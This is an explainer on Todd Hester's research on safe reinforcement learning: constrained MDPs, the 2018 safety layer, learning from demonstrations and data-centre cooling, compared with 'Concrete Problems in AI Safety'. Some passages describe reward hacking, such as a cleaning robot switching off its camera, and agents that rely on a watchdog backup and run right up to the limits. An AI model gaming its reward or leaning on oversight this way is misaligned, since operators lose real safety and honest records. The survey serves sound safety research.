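# Todd Hester on safety constraints in deployed reinforcement learning, compared with long-term AI alignment

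## Hester's research and the record of his views on safety

Todd Hester is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Much RL research uses games and simulators, but Hester has mostly worked on robots, home thermostats and industrial equipment, where a bad action can break something. In the papers he led or co-wrote, safety is part of what makes a learning controller fit to deploy. The controller has to stay within stated limits, start out competent and keep working when conditions change.

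Long-term alignment is research on making increasingly capable and general AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment researchers worry about some of the same failures as engineers who deploy reinforcement learning, often under other names, and about others that an engineer working on a thermostat may never encounter. No statement by Hester on long-term alignment has come to light, so any account of his views on safety has to be inferred from his work, most of it done jointly with others.

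### Career

Hester's *Curriculum vitae* begins well outside AI safety, with circuit design, support for cable routers, and a year at a Boston rehabilitation hospital using machine learning to predict clinical scores for stroke and Parkinson's patients from wearable sensors. Hester completed a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in December 2012 under the roboticist Peter Stone. The thesis presented TEXPLORE, an RL algorithm for robots, which Hester tested on two robot platforms. On a university homepage, Hester explains that robots were hard for the RL methods of the day because a robot has to learn from few samples, choose its actions in real time, and cope with noise and delay in its sensors and motors.

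From April 2013 to December 2015, Hester worked at Nest Labs, the maker of a learning thermostat. Auto-Schedule, an algorithm developed there, learned a household's preferred temperatures from how people turned the dial. Another learned a model of how each home gains and loses heat, then combined it with the electricity tariff so the thermostat could cool the house before prices rose.

Hester joined DeepMind in January 2016 and came to lead an applied research team of about a dozen people, which worked on recommender systems, industrial controls, maps and robotics. The only public project he singles out is the cooling of Google's data centres. The page where he mentions it also lists among the team's aims research on "the challenges preventing us from deploying more ML to products", which is a fair summary of the papers discussed below.

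Hester's homepage and CV describe the DeepMind job in the present tense, but both are out of date. A footnote in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) places his share of the work "during time at Deepmind", which suggests that he had left by then. An undated entry on UT Austin's *Students*, a page about Stone's current and former students, lists him as "Applied Scientist Manager, Amazon". Trea's patent directory page, *Todd Andrew Hester*, includes an Amazon patent on combining data from different sensors, issued in March 2024, that names him. Hester therefore very probably went to Amazon after DeepMind, but whether he is still there in December 2026 is not known. His page in the dblp bibliography, *Todd Hester*, last updated in December 2025, lists no papers after 2021.

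### Reinforcement learning in a cooling plant

To introduce the vocabulary, suppose an RL agent runs the cooling for a data centre and has to save electricity without overheating the servers. The example is hypothetical because Hester describes the Google project as "ML optimization" and does not call it RL.

Every five minutes the agent reads the *state* of the plant, *s*: the temperature in each server hall, the weather, and the servers' workload. It then picks an *action*, *a*, such as a pump speed. The plant moves to a new state *s′* with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*), because the weather and the workload also affect what happens next. The agent then receives a *reward*, *r*(*s*, *a*), a number calculated with a formula the designers wrote, called the reward function. The agent's *policy*, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

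States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, together with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of an RL task. "Markov" refers to an assumption that the current state holds everything one needs to predict the next. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

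π* = arg max over π of E[ *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … ]

The discount factor, γ, sets how much the agent values future rewards relative to immediate ones. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away (a little over eight hours in this plant) counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

This formula has to include everything the designers care about. If the reward is just the electricity saved, the best policy is to switch the cooling off, so the designers add a penalty for heat. Say the reward at each step is minus the kilowatt-hours used, minus *w* points for every degree above 27°C. Suppose that letting a hall run three degrees above 27°C saves 10 kilowatt-hours. With *w* = 2, the agent loses 6 points and gains 10, so, leaving later steps aside, it will overheat the hall. With *w* = 5, it would lose 15 points, so it will not. With either penalty, the agent will still exceed 27°C if doing so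 saves enough electricity. One response is to use a constrained MDP, which keeps quantities such as excess heat separate from the reward and caps them.

A second difficulty is that the agent starts without the transition probabilities and has to learn them by trying actions, perhaps including pump speeds that no human operator would choose. This exploration can destroy servers in the real plant, whereas an overheated hall in a simulator does no damage and the programmers can restart the run.

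### From four challenges to nine

In 2013 Hester and Stone listed four challenges for RL on robots, and safety constraints were not among them. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) summarises that list and extends it to nine challenges, covering systems from drones and thermostats to data centres and recommender systems. The table lists all nine, using the imaginary plant as an example.

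| Challenge on the 2019 list | On the 2013 list? | In the cooling plant |
|---|---|---|
| Training off-line from the fixed logs of an earlier controller | No | Operators' records exist before the agent does anything |
| Learning on the real system from limited samples | Yes | There is one plant, and it runs at its own pace |
| High-dimensional, continuous states and actions | Yes | Many sensors, pumps and valves, each with a range of settings |
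| Safety constraints that the agent should never, or rarely, violate | No | A ceiling on server temperature |
| Partial observability, which can look like drift or randomness | No | Dirt builds up in pipes that have no sensor |
| Reward functions that are unspecified, multi-objective or risk-sensitive | No | Saving energy conflicts with keeping the halls cool |
| Policies that operators can understand | No | Staff want to know why a pump slowed down |
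| Choosing actions in real time | Yes | New settings are due every five minutes |
| Delays in sensors, actuators or rewards | Yes | A hall takes time to warm up after a bad decision |

The four older challenges all concern whether a robot can learn the task at all. One of Hester and Stone's test cases was a robot vehicle whose brakes responded late. They added the vehicle's recent history to the state so that the algorithm could learn the effect of the delay. Meeting these challenges can indirectly improve safety, because a robot that learns in fewer trials has fewer chances to crash, but none of the four requires any limits on what the robot may do.

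In 2019, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues justified adding safety by pointing to the lack of simulators. They argued that some systems, such as data-centre cooling plants, are too complex to model properly. Others vary so much that modelling each instance would be impractical, as when one robot arm has to assemble arbitrary objects. Without a simulator, the agent has to explore and gather its data on the real system. They concluded that engineers cannot collect unlimited data, "nor can we ignore safety during training".

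Requiring an agent to be safe while it learns is stricter than requiring only that the trained agent be safe. In a simulator, researchers can let an agent behave recklessly during training and judge only the result. A real plant has no separate training environment, so the agent has to behave acceptably from its first action. This caution slows learning because the agent tries few unusual settings, and its logs cover only a small part of what the plant can do. Long time steps can slow learning further. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues mention systems where a single step lasts anywhere from an hour to several months.

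The 2019 paper treats safety as something the customer requires, alongside speed and competence, and much of its argument is about getting permission to deploy. It observes that the first policy's performance often decides whether a system's owners will let an RL agent control it. Operators need reassurance about what the controller is trying to do, and an explanation of what went wrong when it fails. The paper ends by advising engineers to work with product owners and other experts on the reward and the safety constraints, to get demonstrations from them, and to explain the algorithm's actions well enough that they are confident to deploy it.

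In 2020 Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested the listed challenges in experiments. They built versions of four standard simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a humanoid figure walk, and added the challenges at adjustable levels of severity. They trained two of the strongest RL algorithms of the time for 30,000 episodes per task, repeating each run with five random seeds. When several challenges were combined, the agents failed quickly, even at mild settings. Because the test environments were simulators, the results show that these algorithms were fragile but are weaker evidence of how a real plant would fare.

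The two lists are weak evidence that Hester changed his mind. He wrote the 2013 list with Stone, and it covered only robots. He wrote the later list with two other co-authors, and it covers far more kinds of system. Between the two, he worked on products used in people's homes and, in 2018, co-wrote a paper on a "safety layer" that corrects an agent's dangerous actions. Any of these could explain the new entry.

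### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is the natural counterpart to the 2019 list for the comparison with alignment. It describes five research problems about accidents, which it defines as cases where a designer has a certain objective in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper sorts the problems by where in the process things went wrong and illustrates each with a fictional office-cleaning robot.

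In two of the problems, the designer specified the wrong objective. A *negative side effect* is damage to something the objective leaves out, such as when the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to the mess. *Reward hacking* means scoring highly in a way that defeats the objective's purpose, such as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess switches off its own camera. More training fixes neither problem, because maximising the objective causes harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

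*Scalable oversight* covers the case where the designer knows the right objective, or can at least check it, but checking takes too many resources to do often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object on the floor.

The last two problems arise even when the objective is correct, because the system learned from too little data or the wrong data. *Safe exploration* means trying unfamiliar actions without causing serious or irreversible harm. A robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. *Robustness to distributional shift* is the ability to notice and cope with conditions that differ from those in training, as when a robot trained in an office is moved to a factory floor.

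Safe exploration and distributional shift are close to the 2019 list's safety constraints and non-stationarity. The lists overlap less on objectives, since Dulac-Arnold and colleagues are mostly concerned with product owners who have not yet worked out what they want to optimise. Scalable oversight has no obvious counterpart among the nine challenges on the 2019 list, which also includes delays and real-time inference, neither of which has an obvious counterpart among the other list's five problems.

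Like Hester's work, the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues is concerned with present dangers. They say that accidents can be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly written objective, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They want problems that are ready for experiment, and they include industrial control among their examples of where exploration could go badly wrong.

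The two papers differ more in what a solution is for. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want an algorithm that engineers can use on many real systems. Amodei and colleagues expect their problems to become more important as AI grows more capable and autonomous, and ask whether existing methods will scale. A fix that works for one cooling plant succeeds by the first standard but leaves most of the question about scaling open.

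### What Hester has said, and which papers are his

No talk or interview in which Hester discusses AI risk or alignment has been found. The two invited talks on Hester's homepage, from 2009 and 2011, are both technical presentations on RL. The opening statement of Hester's CV speaks of applying machine learning to products that will affect many users "in a positive way", which is hardly a position on AI risk or alignment. Hester may also have signed open letters about AI, which would be another kind of evidence. The lack of known statements does not show that Hester is indifferent to long-term risk, since someone can think hard about it and never have occasion to mention it in a paper on robot control.

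dblp lists Hester first on the TEXPLORE work with Stone and on *Deep Q-learning From Demonstrations* (2018), which trains an agent from records of someone already doing the task. He is a co-author, but not the first author, on the papers closest to safety. He is fourth of six on the 2018 safety-layer paper, whose first author is Gal Dalal. He is eighth of ten on a 2020 paper, led by Daniel Mankowitz, about policies that still work when the model of the environment is wrong.

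Hester is the last author on both papers about the challenges of real-world RL. In machine learning, that position often goes to a senior researcher, and Hester was leading an applied team at the time, so he may have shaped the lists of challenges more than his position suggests. However, Gabriel Dulac-Arnold is the first author on both, and the 2020 version lists Dulac-Arnold, Nir Levine and Mankowitz as equal contributors. Hester can reasonably be credited with the ideas about learning quickly and learning from demonstrations, but the treatment of safety as a set of constraints is the work of a group of DeepMind and Google researchers that included him.

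## Safety as limits the agent must not break

A constrained MDP replaces the cooling agent's penalty for heat with a separate limit. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the problem as:

maximise R(π) over policies π, subject to Cᵏ(π) ≤ Vₖ for k = 1, …, K

R(π) is the total reward that policy π earns, Cᵏ(π) is its total *k*-th cost, and Vₖ is the maximum the designers allow for that cost. In the cooling plant, R could be minus the electricity used. One cost could be the number of five-minute steps per day with a hall above 27°C, with a limit of two.

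### Budgets, per-state limits and penalties

A limit of this kind works like a budget. The cost can be a total, a discounted total or an average per step, and in the usual formulation the policy has to meet the limit only in expectation. Suppose a policy overheats no halls on 99 days out of 100, but on the remaining day overheats one for 200 of the 288 steps. It averages two hot steps a day, which is within budget, but it may have ruined the servers. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, also warns that individual runs can break a limit that is met in expectation, and adds that a discounted budget counts later violations for less.

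A per-state limit is stricter. It requires c̄ᵢ(sₜ) ≤ Cᵢ at every step *t*, where c̄ᵢ is a measurement such as temperature and Cᵢ is its ceiling, so a single reading of 27.1°C is a failure. Hester and his co-authors chose this version in their safety-layer paper, *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), and wanted the limit to hold throughout training as well as afterwards.

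Designers could instead increase the penalty. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI gave two reasons why this is unsatisfactory in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the safety they want. If it is too small, the agent behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a well-chosen penalty specifies only how the finished policy should behave, and doesn't require the agent to be safe while it is learning.

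Many constrained algorithms still use a penalty, but they adjust it automatically. A Lagrangian method maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − V), raising the weight λ while C(π) is above the limit V and lowering it when C(π) is below. Ray and colleagues tested two such methods on Safety Gym, 18 simulated tasks in which a robot must reach a goal, press a button or push a box among hazards. They allowed 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. Compared with PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores the hazards, PPO with a Lagrangian penalty cut the excess over this limit by 97%, but earned only 24% of the reward. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, it earned essentially none. Over the whole of training, it still took unsafe steps at about a quarter of PPO's rate.

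Tightening the safety limit does not necessarily help. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) compared Lagrangian PPO with limits of 2 and 25 on similar tasks, and the version with the limit of 2 did worse on both reward and safety.

### The safety layer

Dalal and colleagues took a different route. They let the policy propose whatever it likes and then correct the proposal before it reaches the machine. To do so they need to predict what an action will do to each measurement that has a limit, which they call a safety signal. Their model is:

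c̄ᵢ(s′) ≈ c̄ᵢ(s) + g(s; wᵢ) · a

The model predicts the next reading by adding the effect of the action to the current reading. The action *a* is a list of settings, and *g* is a list of sensitivities, which give how much the signal rises per unit of each setting. A small neural network with weights wᵢ computes the sensitivities from the state, so they can differ between a hot afternoon and a cold night. The model is linear only in the action. Before RL begins, the engineers fit the network to logged transitions by minimising the squared error of its predictions. They do not need to know how the earlier controller chose its actions, so the logs can come from human operators.

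The layer then looks for the action closest to the policy's proposal, μ(s), that keeps every predicted signal within its limit:

minimise ½‖a − μ(s)‖² subject to c̄ᵢ(s) + g(s; wᵢ) · a ≤ Cᵢ for every i

Take the case of one limit, and drop the index. If the proposal already satisfies the limit, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the smallest correction lands exactly on the limit, since going further would change the action needlessly. The Lagrangian is ½‖a − μ‖² + λ(c̄ + g · a − C). Setting its derivative with respect to *a* to zero gives the corrected action:

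a* = μ − λg

Substituting this into c̄ + g · a* = C and solving for λ gives:

λ = max{0, (c̄ + g · μ − C) / (g · g)}

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. With several limits, the layer computes a λ for each and applies the correction for the largest, which is exact if at most one limit is active at a time. The calculation takes three lines of code, and engineers can attach the layer to any controller with continuous actions, whether or not it uses RL.

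Suppose a hall is at 26°C with a limit of 27°C, and the agent decides how far to slow a pump and a fan. The sensitivities g are (3, 1), and the agent proposes (1, 0.5). The model predicts 26 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 29.5°C, which is 2.5 degrees above the limit. Since g · g = 10, λ is 0.25, and the corrected action is (1 − 0.75, 0.5 − 0.25) = (0.25, 0.25). The new prediction is 26 + 0.75 + 0.25 = 27°C. The correction is three times as large for the pump as for the fan because slowing the pump has three times the effect on temperature.

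If the model is wrong and the pump's true sensitivity is 4, the hall reaches 26 + 1 + 0.25 = 27.25°C and breaks the limit, even though the layer's arithmetic was correct. Engineers can guard against this by setting the layer's ceiling below the real limit. With a ceiling of 26.5°C, the corrected action becomes (0.1, 0.2), and the hall reaches only 26.6°C even with the wrong sensitivity.

### What "zero violations" covers

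Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a moving target, along a line in one task and inside a cube in the other. In the remaining two, it fires thrusters to steer a spaceship to a target without touching the walls. For each task they fitted the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions, then trained an agent with DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, using 10 random seeds. With the layer on, they recorded no violations with any seed on any task.

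For comparison, they trained DDPG without the layer and penalised it for coming near a boundary, trying six widths for the penalty zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and the best width differed from task to task. The layer also sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks only agents with the layer learned anything useful. This is partly because the spaceship earns its reward only at the target and a collision ends the episode, so an agent that keeps crashing rarely gets the reward it needs to learn from.

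The zero excludes pretraining, which consisted of 1,000 episodes of random actions that ran until time was up or the agent broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues point out that a backup controller would step in at that moment in a real plant, but somebody would still have to let an agent act at random. Old logs could replace the random actions, though they may contain too little variety. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, found that a building's existing controller had used many of the same settings throughout. Models trained on its records often predicted from the state alone, without using the actions. A safety layer built on such a model would have little information about how to correct an unsafe action.

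The count of zero violations also depends on a safety margin. The ball could move between 0 and 1, but the layer began correcting it outside 0.1 to 0.9, and the spaceship had a gap of 0.05 between the layer's limit and each wall. The agent could therefore cross the layer's limit without it counting as a violation. Leaving such a margin is a sensible way to run a plant, as long as the engineers know roughly how wrong their model can be.

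The layer also makes two assumptions about the plant. The first is that a bad action can be corrected within a step or a few, because the layer looks only one step ahead. Dalal and colleagues argue that this holds for heat flow and pumped water if there is enough slack. It held only partly for the chiller plants in the trial by Luo and colleagues. A change in water flow took effect within about five minutes, but the order in which chillers switched on could change only every few weeks, and the team did not let the agent control it. The second assumption is that only one limit is active at a time. This suits a ball in a box, which is usually nearest to one wall, but it is less plausible for a plant with dozens of limits, where Luo and colleagues sometimes found that no action satisfied all of them.

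The linear model has better support. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* describes a controller that used a coarse linear model and safely regulated a large commercial data centre after a few hours of cautious random exploration. But the controller planned several steps ahead, so its success is not evidence for looking only one step ahead.

### Harder tests and the watchdog

On harder tasks, the layer reduces violations but does not eliminate them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (2023) tested it on a running task with a simulated four-legged "ant". The safety cost fell from 0.48 with plain PPO to 0.087 with the layer, while the reward fell from about 1,513 to 933. The paper's own method had a lower safety cost and a higher reward than the layer.

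Researchers still use the basic idea. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes a data-centre control system that moves each unsafe action to the nearest permitted one and tests whole policies on a simulated copy of the plant before deployment. A review, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), describes a cooling controller that first imitated existing behaviour and then had its actions corrected. This controller broke temperature limits far less often than one trained with penalties. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) had the lowest violation cost of the methods it compared on two tasks from the successor to Safety Gym. However, the researchers trained its correction step on 100,000 examples collected from a random policy, and roughly half were unsafe.

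Corrections can also disrupt learning. In tests on four control tasks, *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) found that frequent interventions abruptly shifted the agent's data, which made training unstable and occasionally caused it to diverge. The faster learning in the 2018 experiments may therefore not carry over to tasks where the layer has to intervene often.

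Most real plants also have a watchdog controller, a conservative backup that takes over when the learned controller nears or crosses a limit. Dalal and colleagues assume that one exists. Because the backup wastes energy, they suggest that the layer's practical benefit is to make takeovers rarer.

In 2019 Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester wrote that engineers should not explicitly rely on a watchdog. The 2020 version of their paper explains that a learned controller that doesn't take account of the limits itself may settle on "degenerate solutions which lazily rely on the watchdog". Suppose the agent is rewarded for saving electricity and the watchdog always intervenes in time. The agent is then never penalized for running the hall right up to the limit and leaving the backup to cool it. The temperature record would show no violations, but the plant's safety would depend entirely on the watchdog.

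A safety layer could have the same effect, but recent results differ. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a simulated quadrotor to loop under a ceiling with a correction layer switched on. The policy did not learn to stay under the ceiling on its own, so the layer has to stay on in use. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the policy was still unsafe without its shield at the end of training, but the shield by then stopped every violation. Some violations had got through early in training, before the shield's model was well calibrated.

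In *CALOS* (2026), also on quadrotors, a drone trained with the layer and then flown without it had an average sideways error 55–74% lower than that of a drone trained with plain PPO. This doesn't necessarily contradict the previous point, because sideways error measures how accurately the drone follows its path, and a drone can fly more accurately and still break a limit. Training with a layer may well improve how the drone flies without it, but removing the layer on that basis would be rash.

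### Cooling systems in service

The best-documented industrial example is a DeepMind system that directly controls the cooling in several Google data centres (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*). An earlier version only made recommendations to staff. Every five minutes, the system reads thousands of sensors and predicts the effects of many combinations of settings. It discards those whose predicted effects are too uncertain, then picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety constraints. DeepMind's software checks the choice against a list of limits that the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system checks it again. If the AI breaks a constraint, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can take over at any time, and the old control rules remain as a backup.

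Gamble and Gao also say that they kept the system to a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for reliability. Even so, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. They do not say how often the fallback took over, so it is hard to judge whether the system relied on it.

Hester does not say which parts of the Google project he worked on, but he is one of six inventors on a related DeepMind patent, *Optimizing Data Center Controls Using Neural Networks* (Evans, Gao and colleagues, 2020). The method in its first claim, reproduced in RPX's *Optimizing data center controls using neural networks*, runs each candidate combination of settings through models specific to each operating constraint. This resembles the system that Gamble and Gao describe, and differs from the 2018 safety layer, which repairs one proposed action instead of choosing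 from a list. It is uncertain whether the Google system counts as RL. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it, for lack of a public primary source, while Luo and colleagues call their own RL algorithm similar to it.

Luo and colleagues, who did not include Hester, were more open about limits in their 2022 trial. DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane tested an RL agent for three months each at a university and a mixed-use commercial building. They alternated days between the agent and Trane's controller, and the agent used 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites.

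The agent had 59 limits on its actions and 24 on future sensor readings. The team could guarantee the action limits, because software can block a forbidden setting. They could only predict whether an action would break a sensor limit, so at each step the agent sampled 100,000 permitted actions and discarded any whose predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, exceeded a limit. The agent stayed within the sensor limits most of the time, about as often as the old controller. Some violations happened because the team had set limits too tight for either controller to meet.

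More recent projects report savings of a similar size. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that an agent controlling airflow into the building cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one pilot region. Meta trained the agent in a physics simulator, which suggests that the lack of simulators, central to the 2019 argument for safe learning, does not apply even to all data centres. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), Zhan and colleagues saved 14–21% of energy in a working data centre in 2025 with an agent trained on existing records. Hester is not known to have worked on either project.

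### Failures that nobody listed

In all these systems, people decide beforehand what to measure and what the limits are. Amodei and colleagues had already pointed out the weakness of this approach in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their example is a robot helicopter programmed to override its policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They accept that hard-coding like this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. An agent running a power grid could fail in so many ways that nobody could write a rule for each.

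The safety layer partly answers this objection. It learns how each action affects a signal, so engineers don't have to script the evasive manoeuvre. But they still have to list the signals. If a pump is shaking itself apart and the engineers set no limit on vibration, the layer will allow every action that keeps the temperature down.

Dario Amodei, first author of *Concrete Problems*, also co-wrote the 2019 benchmark paper, which defends constraints against a related criticism. Critics say that a badly written cost function is as dangerous as a badly written reward, so constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around". Ray and colleagues reply that designers need not write the costs by hand, because methods that learn a reward from human judgements can learn a cost in the same way. They also expect that keeping the "don'ts" separate will make safety rules easier to learn and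 to carry over between tasks, as with a rule against hitting people, which applies whatever the robot is building.

This is a good argument for keeping rewards and limits separate, but the paper's experiments do not test it. They use only hand-written costs, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the claims about easier learning and transfer are conjectures. Learning costs from people would help with dangers that are easy to recognise and hard to define, but the learned costs would still omit any danger that none of those people had recognised.

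The reply also leaves open how an agent can learn about a danger without encountering it. Ray and colleagues concede that standard algorithms without a memory of past data "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". That is tolerable in Safety Gym, where the penalty for touching a hazard is one point. But if a failure can happen only once, the agent would need an accurate model of the danger beforehand. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey of per-state methods, discusses a later method related to the safety layer. On several benchmarks, this method had zero violations after training, but its formal guarantee holds only if the learned cost function is perfect, which the survey calls hard to prove.

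## Learning from demonstrations and coping with changed conditions

An agent can learn to avoid some dangers without encountering them if it starts from records of somebody doing the job properly. Many industrial systems have such records because a person or an older controller ran them before anyone considered RL. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017) presented DQfD, an algorithm that learns from such records. They point out that deep RL typically finds a good policy only after millions of steps of very poor performance, far too many for an agent that has to learn on the real system.

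### How DQfD works

DQfD builds on deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

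Taking the maximum causes trouble when the agent has only demonstrations to learn from. Suppose the operators of the cooling plant have always run a pump at 50%, 60% or 70% of full speed. Their logs then contain no data to correct the network's estimate for 10%, which might be very high by accident. If so, the maximum is that estimate, and the error spreads to all the states that lead there. The agent may end up preferring 10% only because it has no data on that speed.

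Hester and colleagues deal with this by adding a margin loss:

J_E = max over a of [Q(s, a) + l(a_E, a)] − Q(s, a_E)

Here a_E is the demonstrator's action, and the margin *l* is 0 for that action and 0.8 for every other. If the network assigns a value of 10 to the demonstrated action (60%) and 12 to the untried one (10%), the loss is (12 + 0.8) − 10 = 2.8. Training raises the first value and lowers the second, and the loss reaches zero once the demonstrated action's value exceeds every other action's by at least 0.8.

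The full training objective has four parts:

J = J_DQ + λ₁J_n + λ₂J_E + λ₃J_L2

J_DQ is the squared gap between a value estimate and its one-step target. J_n instead uses a target with ten steps of actual reward, so a reward late in a demonstration quickly affects the values of earlier steps. J_L2 penalises large network weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise a small set of demonstrations. The margin loss alone would train the network to imitate the demonstrator, but its values would be inconsistent from one state to the next, leaving RL without a sound basis for improvement.

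Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2020 experiments when they trained agents only on logs. D4PG, one of their two standard algorithms, failed to learn any of the four tasks. An algorithm that keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour did reasonably well at making a two-legged and a four-legged figure walk, but failed on the other two tasks.

DQfD pretrains on the demonstrations for 750,000 updates before the agent begins to act. The agent then stores its own experience in a replay memory and keeps learning from examples drawn from it. When the memory is full, new experience overwrites the agent's oldest data but never the demonstrations. On the hardest games in the Atari test, the agent drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on, because they became more useful as it reached new screens. A rival method that only started with demonstrations in its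 memory did worse on both games used for comparison.

### What the Atari test measured

Hester and colleagues tested DQfD on 42 randomly selected Atari games. A human player played each game between three and twelve times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 recorded steps per game. They compared DQfD with a strong version of deep Q-learning that used no demonstrations and with a network trained only to copy the player.

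Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored the version without demonstrations on 41 of the 42 games. That version took about 83 million steps on average to catch up. In a plant that makes one decision every five minutes, 83 million steps would take almost 800 years. DQfD also beat the player's best recorded game on 14 of the 42, while pure imitation fell short of it on all 42. One of the 14 is Road Runner, where agents typically score highly through an exploit unlike human play.

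Much of DQfD's advantage came early in training. Over each algorithm's best three million steps, the baseline had the higher average score on 22 games. Demonstrations made a more lasting difference on some games where rewards are rare. On Montezuma's Revenge, the baseline averaged 0.1 points and DQfD averaged 4,638, still far below the human demonstrator's lowest score of 32,300.

This is good evidence that demonstrations give an agent a competent start, which reduces its need for blind trial and error. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the test measured scores in video games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where mistakes harm no one. An agent can have a high average score and still occasionally make a move that would be disastrous in a real plant.

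DQfD also kept taking random actions 1% of the time. In the cooling plant, with 288 decisions a day, this would mean about three random settings a day. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei and colleagues had already noted that this kind of exploration, known as epsilon-greedy, does nothing to avoid dangerous situations.

Demonstrations of competent work also contain little information about danger. The margin loss pushes the estimated value of every untried action at least 0.8 below that of the demonstrated one, whether the action is harmless or ruinous. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that safety violations will probably be very rare in a system's logs, and that operators often assume the safety limits without specifying them. An agent trained on such logs could learn to keep a hall at 25°C without learning what happens at 40°C.

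In 2016, a year before DQfD, Amodei and colleagues proposed using demonstrations to make exploration safer. They suggested that a small set of demonstrations could provide a baseline policy, and that designers could then limit how far the agent explores away from it. DQfD gets a baseline policy from demonstrations but does not limit exploration in this way, since its random actions can be any of the available ones. Hester and colleagues do not cite the 2016 paper, and they argue for demonstrations mainly because they speed up learning and improve early performance. An engineer who wanted to limit exploration would have to add that separately, for instance by putting a safety layer after the policy.

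### Robots that insert parts

DQfD chooses from a fixed list of actions, 18 in the Atari games, but a robot arm needs continuous ones. In *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (2017), Vecerik, Hester and colleagues therefore added demonstrations to DDPG, the algorithm Dalal and colleagues later used to test the safety layer. In simulation, the robot had to insert a peg into a hole, a hard drive into a computer case, a two-pronged plastic clip into a housing, and a flexible cable into a socket. For each task, a person guided a real arm through 100 demonstrations of about five seconds each.

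Over 64 trials per task, DDPG with demonstrations outperformed plain DDPG, even when it was rewarded only for a completed insertion and plain DDPG had a carefully tuned reward for getting closer to the goal. It usually needed a quarter to a half as many steps as the demonstrator, and it learned the simulated clip task from a single demonstration. Vecerik and colleagues also found that it learned the clip task on a physical robot faster than plain DDPG, but they report only two runs.

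A second paper, *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues, 2018), tested physical robots much more thoroughly. The researchers moved the socket two to four centimetres between attempts and gave the robot a camera. They recorded 20 to 30 successful demonstrations and an equal number of deliberate failures, such as inserting only one prong of the clip. After 20 minutes of practice, which took roughly two hours including resets and computation, the robot succeeded on 97% of attempts with a peg that had half a millimetre of clearance. With the clip, it succeeded on 77%, rising to 98% after about eight hours. Imitation alone succeeded on about 40% of attempts with the clip. These 2018 figures are a poor guide to what robots trained this way can do now.

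The deliberate failures partly make up for the lack of bad examples in ordinary logs, but they show ways of failing at the task and say nothing about breaking the robot. For that, the team relied on conventional engineering. They capped the speed of each joint at 0.1 radians per second. The agent's commands passed through a layer that ran 100 times a second and computed the actual velocity as:

v = v_a − στ

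Here v_a is the velocity the agent commanded, τ is the measured joint torque, corrected for gravity, and σ sets how readily the arm yields. When the arm pushes against something, τ rises and the arm yields. An attempt also ended if the arm strayed too far or twisted too much.

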